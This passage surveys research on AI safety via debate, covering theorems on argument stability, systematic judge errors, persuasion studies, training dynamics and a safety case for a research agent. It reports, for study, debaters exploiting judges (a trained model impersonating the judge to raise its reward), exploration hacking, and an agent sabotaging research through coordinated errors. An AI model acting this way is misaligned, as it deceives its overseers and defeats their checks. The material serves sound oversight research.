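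The bound also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. For 99 studies of a drug, it would have 90 digits. The theorem is therefore useful only when q is small, but the drug example is stable because it has many separate pieces of evidence.

The protocol helps less when a claim has few subclaims. A mathematical proof split into two halves at each level has ρ = 2 and q = 2, so ρ^d equals the number of leaves. The guaranteed payoff is no better than if Bob picked branches at random in an ordinary debate. The protocol does better only where ρ is much smaller than q. For example, with nine subclaims, six of them true, ρ is 3. At depth 10, ρ^d is about 59,000, while the tree has about 3.5 billion leaves.

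A second theorem describes where training should end up, at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy, Bob gives his best reply, and Alice can't do better with another strategy. The theorem requires Alice to have a stable argument that she fully understands for all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. It also requires training to miss the equilibrium by no more than the same amount. Under these conditions, Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

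Suppose developers want 90% accuracy, so that ε is 2%. At depth 10 with ρ = 2, stable arguments can be missing for at most about one question in 100,000. With ρ = 4, the limit is one in 210 million. This limit may be harder to meet than stability itself. Very few unusual questions would break the condition, although training wouldn't necessarily fail as a result.

### True arguments that lose

If a true argument isn't stable enough, Bob can defeat it by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Suppose a claim needs 100 true subclaims, all 100 are true, and the protocol allows ρ = 4. With a single split, an honest Bob would pay Alice 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice can win only 0.01 when a person confirms the subclaim she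 picks, and Bob pays less by lying. An honest Bob would give the same estimates if one of the 100 subclaims were false and nobody knew which.

Setting ρ to 100 would protect Alice, because Bob would lose only 0.0001 by being honest and more by lying. But her guaranteed payoff would also be that small, even with a single split.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. The limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff holds whether or not her argument is stable, so she can't use an unstable argument to profit from a lie. Developers could also tell from a low average payoff that training had failed. But this protection applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still favor a false answer on a particular one.

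Alice can make an unstable argument stable by basing each claim on many pieces of evidence and following the majority. This is safe only if the pieces are independent enough. The protocol doesn't check this, so someone outside the debate has to establish it.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Brown-Cohen and co-authors defend the restriction by arguing that we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence and relies on imprecise human judgement at every step. With a 1% error rate per step, people would judge every step of a 100-step argument correctly only 37% of the time, so a protocol that accepted such arguments would require more precision than its judges have.

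But this is a reason to distrust the argument, not to think its conclusion false. How strong a reason it is depends on how imprecise the judgements are. If each of 1,000 steps has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the whole argument fails only 0.1% of the time, even though ρ may be 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two classes.

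Contracts don't seem to fall into either. The paper on doubly-efficient debate uses them as its main example because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, and because their meaning depends on human judgement. The claim that every clause is sound is false if even one clause is unsound. If people's judgements of 1,000 clauses are noisy, K can be close to 1,000 and K² close to a million, so asking people about each clause separately would take less human effort. The claim that no line of a program contains a backdoor has the same form. Requiring stability therefore excludes claims like these, where developers most need a reliable answer.

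Alice can sometimes add redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine her submitting a program change with enough tests that doubts about any single test don't matter. That would make "the program behaves as intended in normal use" a stable claim. It would do little to stabilize the claim about backdoors, because a backdoor may respond only to an input that none of the tests contains.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

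*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and answers each subclaim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the claim is to those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges a leaf.

Bob sets the odds by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while giving any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from complexity theory, and it equals ρ. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's claim is false. In the drug example, he picks at random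 among the studies that Alice says support the drug, and has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not know which of them are true, so Alice can't defeat him by hiding an error where neither of them can find it. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that every Alice has some Bob who can hold her in check on average, though that Bob may have to be complicated.

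But the new protocol's guarantee still weakens with depth. Its guaranteed chance of catching a lie is 1/ρ^d, which at depth 10 is 1 in 1,024 for ρ = 2 and about 1 in a million for ρ = 4. A cleverer way of choosing leaves can't make much difference either. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human answers. At depth 10, that is 820 for ρ = 2 and about 839,000 for ρ = 4. This holds even if the judge can see the entire tree and has an honest Bob to help.

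The lower limit assumes that the leaves all ask different questions and that the protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. Mathematicians have much more powerful methods for checking ordinary computations, but they rely on the details of how the computation works. Applying them here would require something like reading the code that produces a person's judgement, which the paper describes as implausible. It leaves open whether weaker knowledge about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits of what Alice can compute.

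In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question a different assumption, that debate will have two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They think this may be unrealistic and propose proofs in which a single model convinces the judge. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, however, their method also needs either a conclusion that survives errors in a small share of the human answers, or human answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgements probably don't follow such a pattern, so even with a single model there is still a limit on how much the conclusion may depend on its parts.

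## Systematic human errors, and debates that end up on them

Even a low error rate at the leaves gives little protection if debaters learn which leaves people get wrong. Suppose the judge in the game about primes believes that 91 is prime but is right about every other number from 0 to 127, an error rate below 1%. The range contains 31 primes, but Alice claims 32. She gives the true count for every part of the range without 91, and one too many for every part that includes it. Bob follows the false counts down to 91, the judge calls it prime, and Alice wins. If she had truthfully claimed 31, Bob could have led the debate to 91 and won.

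If the judge instead got one random number wrong in each debate, Alice couldn't plan around the mistake, and her lie would succeed only once in 128 debates. Asking more judges would make the lie succeed even less often, but it wouldn't help with 91 if most of them also thought 91 was prime.

Predictable mistakes also do more harm in larger trees, which are more likely to contain one. If Bob knows where the mistakes are and chooses every branch, he can defeat a true claim by leading the debate to just one of them. Every leaf must then be right for the true claim to be safe, even though the judge visits only one leaf.

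Debaters can learn to do this without intending to, because training reinforces whatever wins. If a debater tends to win debates about certain questions, it will learn to bring those questions up. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players.

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) suggests juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but they can make shared errors worse. For example, if 70% of people hold a misconception, a majority of seven randomly chosen jurors will be wrong about 87% of the time. Debaters who can predict a jury's verdicts have a reason to look for such misconceptions.

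### Letting Bob overrule some human answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a rule for mistakes that nobody can locate in advance. He starts with a procedure that queries a human oracle and would give safe answers if people made no mistakes, or perhaps if they made only random ones, but their actual mistakes make it unsafe. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, counting common questions more than rare ones. He leaves it to other methods to handle mistakes whose location is known.

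In Irving's debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever a person answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other he likes.

Suppose the 128 numbers in the primes example are the only questions, all equally common, and ε is 1%. Bob can then overwrite one answer. If Alice claims 32 primes, he replaces the judge's answer for 91 with the correct one and wins. But Bob doesn't have to be honest, so he can also defeat any other exact count, including the true one. Alice can still win by claiming that fewer than 40 of the numbers are prime, because the judge would count 32 and Bob could raise that to 33 at most.

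If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers. This protects against people's real mistakes because those mistakes are one of the sets that Bob could mark. If a false claim depends on them, he can correct them all.

The drawback is that many true claims lose. Suppose the 243 leaves in the earlier tree are all true and are the only questions. With ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite two of them. That is enough to defeat a conclusion that needs every leaf, but not one that needs only two of the three branches at each node, because he would have to overwrite at least 32 leaves to reverse it.

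### Questions people usually meet and questions debaters choose

The rule depends on which questions we count. Irving distinguishes the *natural distribution*, such as the questions people normally receive, from the *induced distribution*, the questions that reach the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. The two can be very different.

Suppose people normally meet 10,000 equally common questions and get 100 of them wrong, so their error rate is 1%. If trained debaters bring each of those 100 questions to a leaf ten times as often as each of the others, judges will be wrong in about 9% of debates. At a hundred times as often, judges will be wrong in about half, and at two hundred times, in about 67%. The error rate rises even though people answer each question as well as before, because the debaters have changed how often each question comes up.

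One reason to count by the induced distribution is that developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the leaves. People would then be wrong on 67% of questions, and a Bob who could overwrite only 1% couldn't correct most of their mistakes. Raising ε to 67% would let him correct them all, but it would also let him defeat almost any true argument.

Counting by the natural distribution creates the opposite problem. Bob can now mark all 100 difficult questions, because they make up only 1% of what people normally meet. But he could also mark a different 1% that contains every question relevant to a true claim. Questions that people never normally meet don't count toward his 1%, so if debaters bring them up, Bob can overwrite all of them. Developers may not even know the natural distribution. Irving says that whichever distribution they use, they are still assuming that people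 are right about the rest.

### A copy of Bob that marks the questions

Bob also needs a way to state which questions he has marked. The full list would usually be too long to write down, so Irving uses saved copies, as in cross-examination. At the start of the debate, after Bob has seen the top question, the system saves a copy of him, called Cliff. Whenever the procedure is about to use a human answer, it asks Cliff whether to reject it. Cliff returns to his saved state after each question, so he can't adapt his choices to the course of the debate. To check that he doesn't reject more than he is allowed to, the system also tests him on questions drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

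So Cliff must have worked out a great deal before the debate begins, which Irving says could be very hard. It might be easier to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving doesn't know how. The same questions for people can come up in different branches, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance among the branches.

The result about Alice's winning arguments also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can mark only sets of questions that have a fairly simple description. If people's mistakes follow no simple pattern, he may be unable to mark them all, though Alice may also find them harder to exploit. Irving's intuition is that a useful result is still possible, but he isn't confident.

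### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions developers would ask people have no set of correct answers to check their responses against.

Irving replied that some answers become more accurate with more effort, for example when a team with more expertise takes more time. Developers could compare such answers with ordinary ones on a sample of questions, provided they know which distribution to sample from. If a random sample of only about 300 ordinary answers contained no mistakes, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. But the team would find only the mistakes that more effort reveals. If its members share a mistaken belief with everyone else, the measured error rate will be too low. For a disagreement about values,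 there may be no better answer.

Irving also suggested setting ε as high as useful work allows. Developers would choose a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stopped making progress, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. They would get as much protection as the task allowed, but would not know whether people's real error rate was below the chosen ε.

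Wei Dai also asked what kinds of questions have an argument that can survive so many errors, and gave an analogy suggesting there may be few such questions. In the analogy, the human oracle is replaced with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about that program and every program relevant to it, because together they are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε.

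Human questions could have the same problem. Suppose a debate about a metro line depends on 200 questions about that city, out of ten million that people might face. Those 200 are 0.002% of the total, so with ε at 1%, Bob could overwrite them all. Counting only questions about the metro line would prevent this, but developers would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about that subject, which is much harder to be confident of than a low average error rate across all ten million questions. Arguments that depend on general knowledge from many fields should do better, because Bob would have to overwrite a larger share of the questions to defeat them.

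### Judges who already believe something

The belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018 is an obvious source of shared errors, because many judges start with the same beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone with no prior leaning who doesn't know which side an untrusted model favors.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges with prior beliefs. They had 507 people judge statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever achieved controlled fusion. In one condition, participants read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended a true and a false statement, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers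 combined several people's verdicts, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

So debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, although more than 40% of the individual verdicts were still wrong. But the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended, rather than letting them choose questions where they expected people to be wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about the average case, not the worst case.

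Their model judges often did less well. When they instructed one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a false general belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. In panels of copies of this model, most of them given the false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and seven judges did no better than three. The models may partly have been following the instruction to answer from a certain point of view, so this isn't a clean measure of how firmly they believed anything. But the panel result is a direct example of a vote failing because the voters share an error.

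Other experiments suggest that debate may help least where judges most need it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most from debates about disputed factual claims, improving by 15.2%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tended to choose the position that suited the judge's described character over the one they had previously favored. In an experiment with 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

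### How far AI arguments move people

Experiments on AI persuasion without an opposing debater suggest how much a capable AI system can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

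The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per message on average, while the elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the systems to human speed and message length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants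 felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. This fading would do little to protect a debate, because the judge gives a verdict right after reading the arguments.

The study doesn't show how often a judge would choose the wrong answer. Questions such as whether to support a policy or give to a charity usually have no answer that the researchers could check, and in a debate an equally capable opponent could challenge each claim. Debates also often have word limits, which would remove some of the advantage from volume. But a debate would still depend on the opponent to expose false claims and on the judge to recognise that they had been exposed.

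### Correct verdicts that still influence the judge

Even if the judge accepts only true statements and reaches the right verdict, a debater may influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice, one of the debaters, can prove it in several ways. If she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, she can choose the evidence that points towards neglect. A judge who later has to decide who should pay for the repairs may then already have an opinion.

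This can happen without any intention to mislead. Suppose a program has to find one marked entry in a list, and three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If it searches at random, the entry it finds will be in that half 75% of the time. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but its position is also evidence of where most of the others are. A program that favors one half when it searches can therefore control what its answers suggest, while still giving only correct ones.

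Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, so Alice can shift each one slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to reveal about the side question. A shift Δ of less than 1/(2,400 × K), where K is the sensitivity of the whole argument, hardly changes her chance of winning. But over T steps, the transcript's information about the side question grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, and could eventually be enough to settle it.

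For K = 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. Δ² × T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this method would matter mainly in extremely long arguments. The result also requires steps whose outcome is uncertain, because a nearly certain answer leaves little room for a shift. It measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a person would notice that information or be misled by it, and Holland and colleagues didn't test it on people.

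They also propose a partial defence, which lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps as well as her error at a single step. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but a constant shift doesn't, so a window of 10,000 steps can reveal shifts a hundred times smaller than a window of one step can. In their theorem, an Alice who reports honestly still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking for longer windows. The defence covers only persistent shifts in the stated probabilities, so Alice could still choose, from several true proofs that the bridge is unsafe, the one that makes neglect look most likely.

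## What a verdict on one leaf teaches the model being trained

A wrong verdict in one debate does harm only if someone acts on it. In training, though, developers run many thousands of debates, and the system learns from all the verdicts together. Some of the judge's errors average out, but the system picks up others.

### From the leaf to the reward

In the debate about primes, the judge found only that 15 isn't prime. Alice lost, so a training algorithm would make all her choices in that debate slightly less likely, including the total of seven, the splits, the choice of 15 and even her correct count of four primes from 0 to 7. A single verdict therefore carries very little information about any one choice. Penalizing the correct count does no lasting harm, because correct counts also appear in debates that she wins, so over many debates they are rewarded more than false ones.

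*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind system in which Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges. The team gets more information from each debate in two ways. First, the judge votes eight times and the reward is the average, so if six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Second, the team picks one turn at random and has the system write several versions of it after the same beginning, which makes it easier to see how much that turn contributed. The team's summary explains that after training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's criticism makes the reward for that answer more accurate during training.

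Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes giving feedback at each step of a debate. Suppose a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten, and the other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the judge finds the objection decisive, the second AI gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI can then reply, for example, that a friend would take the kitten, and the judge scores that reply the same way. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points.

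The penalty is larger than the reward because the debate may end at any moment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it ends right after a false objection earns its reward, and that otherwise the opponent exposes the objection and the penalty is subtracted. If the reward and the penalty were both 1 point, the false objection would earn 0.1 points on average, which is better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it would lose 0.8 points on average.

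### How noise slows learning

Suppose a verdict favors the better of two answers with probability 1/2 + δ. After n debates, the better answer's share of wins is typically within about 1/(2√n) of that value. It takes about 1/δ² debates for δ to be twice this typical error. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of debates needed to teach the model which answer is better.

In a deep tree, δ can be very small. When each level has the same independent chance of reversing the result, the formula for a single path gives these figures:

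| Depth | Right verdicts, 10% error per level | Debates needed | Right verdicts, 1% error per level | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | about 40 | 95% | about 5 |
| 10 | 55% | about 350 | 91% | about 6 |
| 20 | 50.6% | about 30,000 | 83% | about 9 |

These numbers are illustrations. They apply to two answers to a single question, while a real system compares many answers and carries over what it learns from one question to the next. The growth with depth matters more than the exact figures. At 10% error, each extra level multiplies the number of debates by about 1.6, but at 1% error, an extra level hardly changes the number.

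With Demski's scoring, the number of repetitions needed doesn't grow with depth. A verdict on a single step that is right 90% of the time needs about six, wherever the step is in the tree. But the judge then has to assess the claims near the top, which are the hardest, and may be wrong about them far more than 10% of the time. Demski also expects his version to solve a smaller class of problems, because the judge evaluates each claim on its merits instead of trusting the debaters to have found the weakest branch.

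In one of the DeepMind experiments, the team gave Bob fixed solutions to criticise and used the correct answers to reward him. He learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong himself, but he made slow progress when he had to get the judge to reach the right verdict. The team suspects the judge was too noisy and too stubborn. More training would help with noise, but it may do little against a judge who won't change their mind.

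Noise is also less of a problem for a model that imitates the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed such models because people don't have time to judge every debate. They note that a system trained on examples can improve on those examples only by removing unsystematic errors. If one judge in ten misreads a number by accident, the model can learn the right answer from the other nine, but it will learn that 91 is prime if most judges think so.

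### Errors that the system learns

When the judge's error is systematic, more debates make the model more likely to learn it, just as a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when most jurors share a misconception. The DeepMind team saw this happen when it trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose and then fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. She also learned to use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes couldn't prevent this, because all eight came from the same model and shared its weaknesses.

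When Bob took part and the length of his criticism was limited, this took much longer to develop or didn't appear. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The gain at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* hypothesises that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

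A model can also learn the wrong lesson from random errors if some leaves are noisier than others. Suppose a false claim wins 10% of the time when the debate ends at a crisp question and 40% of the time when it ends at a vague one. No debater can predict which verdicts will be wrong, but one who often defends false claims will learn to steer towards vague questions. Random error therefore merely slows learning if debaters have little control over the error rate, but they have a lot of control in a tree that mixes crisp questions with vague ones.

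### Paying for probabilities

What the model learns from a verdict also depends on how the verdict is turned into a reward. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, for example, only naming a winner would reward a debater who claims 99.99% confidence over an honest one who says 98%. Their remedy is a logarithmic score, which gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true.

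The overconfident debater scores 0.02 more if the claim is true, but the honest debater scores 5.3 more if it is false. Over 100 cases, the honest debater loses about 2 points in the 98 true ones and gains about 10.6 in the two false ones, for an average advantage of about 0.09 *nats* (the unit of information for natural logarithms) per case. Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

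This lesson comes mostly from rare events, so it can take a while to learn. After ten such claims, there is an 82% chance that all of them were true and the honest debater is still behind. After 150 claims, there is a 95% chance that at least one was false, which is enough to put the honest debater ahead.

Debaters trained on this score also learn to allow for the judge's mistakes. If the judge errs at random on 1% of claims, a claim that is 99.99% likely to be true gets a favorable verdict only about 99% of the time, so a debater scores best by saying 99%. The difference is small for one claim, but over 30 independent steps it lowers the implied chance that the whole argument is right from 99.7% to 74%, as in the physics example. A sound argument could therefore look doubtful even if nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

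Claims that depend on each other need another adjustment. Suppose Alice's case requires both A and B, and Bob knows that they can't both be true but not which one is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano have him give B's probability on the assumption that A is true. He can then say 50% for A and 0% for B, which rules out both being true.

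### When a debater is losing

A debater who is behind has a reason to take risks. Suppose Bob is 10 points behind and can try a reckless argument that is equally likely to put him 5 points ahead or 35 points behind. On average, the argument loses him 5 points. He should still try it if only winning counts, because he loses otherwise, but not if his reward is the difference in points.

A longer debate is one such gamble. If each level has a 10% chance of reversing the result, the side that should lose wins 10% of the time after one level but 45% after ten. This noise gives the losing debater a reason to prolong the debate for as many levels as possible.

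Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses the next branch, and if both will, the system picks one of them at random. The penalty was meant to stop dishonest debaters from repeatedly raising the same question to keep the debate from reaching a claim the judge could understand. In the example, a second level raises the losing side's chance from 10% to 18%, so a penalty of more than 8% of the value of winning would outweigh the gain. But an honest debater who had to accept an 8% penalty ten times would lose 80% of the value of winning.

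Developers could instead penalise both debaters when a debate ends in confusion. Demski quotes an objection from Vojtech Kovarik, who favours a zero-sum game. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If confusion means a draw, the debater should mention the flaw. If it means both lose, it may be better to keep quiet, so the penalty would also deter some honest objections. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, allowing draws gave results no better than training Alice alone.

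In those experiments, one version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned only the votes that Alice didn't get. He learned to complain about small ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This rarely won him a majority, but it sometimes won him a few of the eight votes. Averaging the votes gives a smoother signal than a majority verdict, but it also rewards Bob for raising a little doubt about a correct solution.

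### Learning honesty level by level

A verdict at the bottom of a tree is useful feedback on the top answer only if the debaters behaved well on the way down. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski argues that this makes honesty hard to learn. He distinguishes statements that no single reply could overturn from statements that would survive a whole debate. A slight advantage for honesty can be enough for debaters to learn to make the first kind, because a false statement often has an obvious refutation and soon stops winning. Learning to make the second kind requires the rest of the debate to be mostly honest already. Until then, debaters have no reason to trace an error to its source, and may learn to hide it deeper in the argument.

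Suppose that, early in training, each of five levels gives the right result only 55% of the time. By the formula for noisy verdicts, the lowest level could learn from about 400 debates, but the top answer would need about 40 billion. If the four lower levels first improved to 90%, the top answer would need only about 2,400. So the levels can learn in order from the bottom up, but the top learns almost nothing until the others have improved. If one lower level is right less than half the time, the reward favors wrong answers at the top.

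Under the usual rules, judges are supposed to trust unchallenged claims, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. Demski also doesn't want judges to have to pretend this is true at a stage of training when many claims are false.

One commenter replied that if only a few claims are false, honest debaters can refute them. This gives a clear training signal, and judges can soon trust the lower levels. If many claims are false, having a judge who trusts nothing doesn't solve the problem either, because a few bad claims are enough to ruin a tree. Finding a good answer could then take an enormous number of debates. Demski suggests building trust in stages. Developers would first train debaters with an unaided judge, then freeze that system and let the judge consult it while training the next one. Each new system could handle somewhat harder arguments, though its debaters might be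 dishonest for a while as they learned to use the judge's new abilities.

Rohin Shah questioned whether Demski's scoring would help. If every statement, true or false, has some reply that convinces the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. With a penalty of 2 points, the first debater could lie and the second could concede, fearing that the first would answer a true refutation with another convincing lie. If arguments end before the debate does, an honest debater gets the last word, and an ordinary verdict at the end is enough.

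Demski largely accepted this. He still thought that convincing lies might exist but be harder to find than true refutations. A system that had learned to be honest would then be unlikely to start lying, because small changes towards lying would produce unconvincing lies that lose debates. But he said that spelling out this assumption had made him less confident in debate, because the assumption would be hard to establish.

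The DeepMind results suggest that the first answer can improve even when the reply to it is dishonest. In one experiment, the team weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it. Alice soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, while Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors. Her accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in debates without the instruction. But Bob's criticism was the only turn beneath her answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether honesty can spread upwards through five or ten levels.

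### Using an error rate in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its 2025 sketch of one for debate, the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, turns the effect of training into an error rate, also written ε. Here ε is the share of the trained system's answers or actions that are wrong, not the share of wrong judgements at the leaves. The argument needs four claims:

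1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
3. Its error rate doesn't rise above ε during deployment, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The first claim is hard to check because verdicts only teach debaters about moves they have tried. A system might avoid a successful counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. UK AISI suggests holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If he can't reduce her reward much, that is some evidence that the debaters hadn't been holding back. The DeepMind team ran a related check by pairing each player with slightly earlier and later versions of the opponent. Alice seemed to stop improving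 after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%. This suggests training had settled, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither player tried.

For the second claim, UK AISI expects random errors in human judgement to "wash out over the course of training" and is concerned only with systematic ones. That is reasonable if debaters can't seek out the noisiest questions and training includes enough debates for the depth of the tree. Developers would have to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model standing in for them adds few of its own. They could compare human verdicts with known answers in fields like mathematics, but the results might not carry over to other fields. UK AISI also says it is hard to know how low systematic error would need to be.

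The fourth claim depends on how the AI is used. UK AISI considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report before the company resets the data centre. The company uses the report only if it passes several debates. UK AISI leaves out questions that involve value judgements and assumes that people have less systematic bias about the remaining questions. It treats every error as if it had the worst possible outcome, then asks how many bad actions would be enough to sabotage the research.

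Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period, 1% of them are wrong, and sabotage takes 30 wrong actions. The agent makes ten errors per period on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. A 1% error rate averaged over many periods wouldn't rule out sabotage, because an agent that made no errors in 99 periods and 1,000 in the hundredth would have the same rate. The argument needs a limit on errors within each period, and it fails if copies of the agent can coordinate across periods. Requiring a report to pass several debates helps only if those debates don't share the same error.

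A low average error rate is enough when serious harm would take many mistakes and developers can retrain the system before that many occur. Research suggestions that people test before relying on them may meet these conditions, but irreversible decisions don't. At an error rate of 1%, a system that makes 100 such decisions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong if its errors are independent, and retraining it afterwards doesn't undo the damage. UK AISI says that its argument doesn't hold in such high-stakes uses, and that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of it even for the research agent.

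## What experiments with many levels or many steps have found

Most figures for deep trees come from formulas, and only a few experiments so far have used enough levels or steps to test them. AI models have completed a chain of more than a million steps without a mistake, where every step had one right answer. On open-ended tasks, quality has fallen after only two or three levels.

### People who each saw part of a question

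Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested the idea behind amplification with people in place of AI systems. It called the idea *factored cognition* (Ought, 2018), or splitting the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. In a related experiment, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, people worked on maths and programming problems in ten-minute turns. One problem about primes needed a fast primality test, which a participant could write in a single turn without understanding the whole problem. The experiment provides only limited evidence, and most questions don't contain such a self-contained piece.

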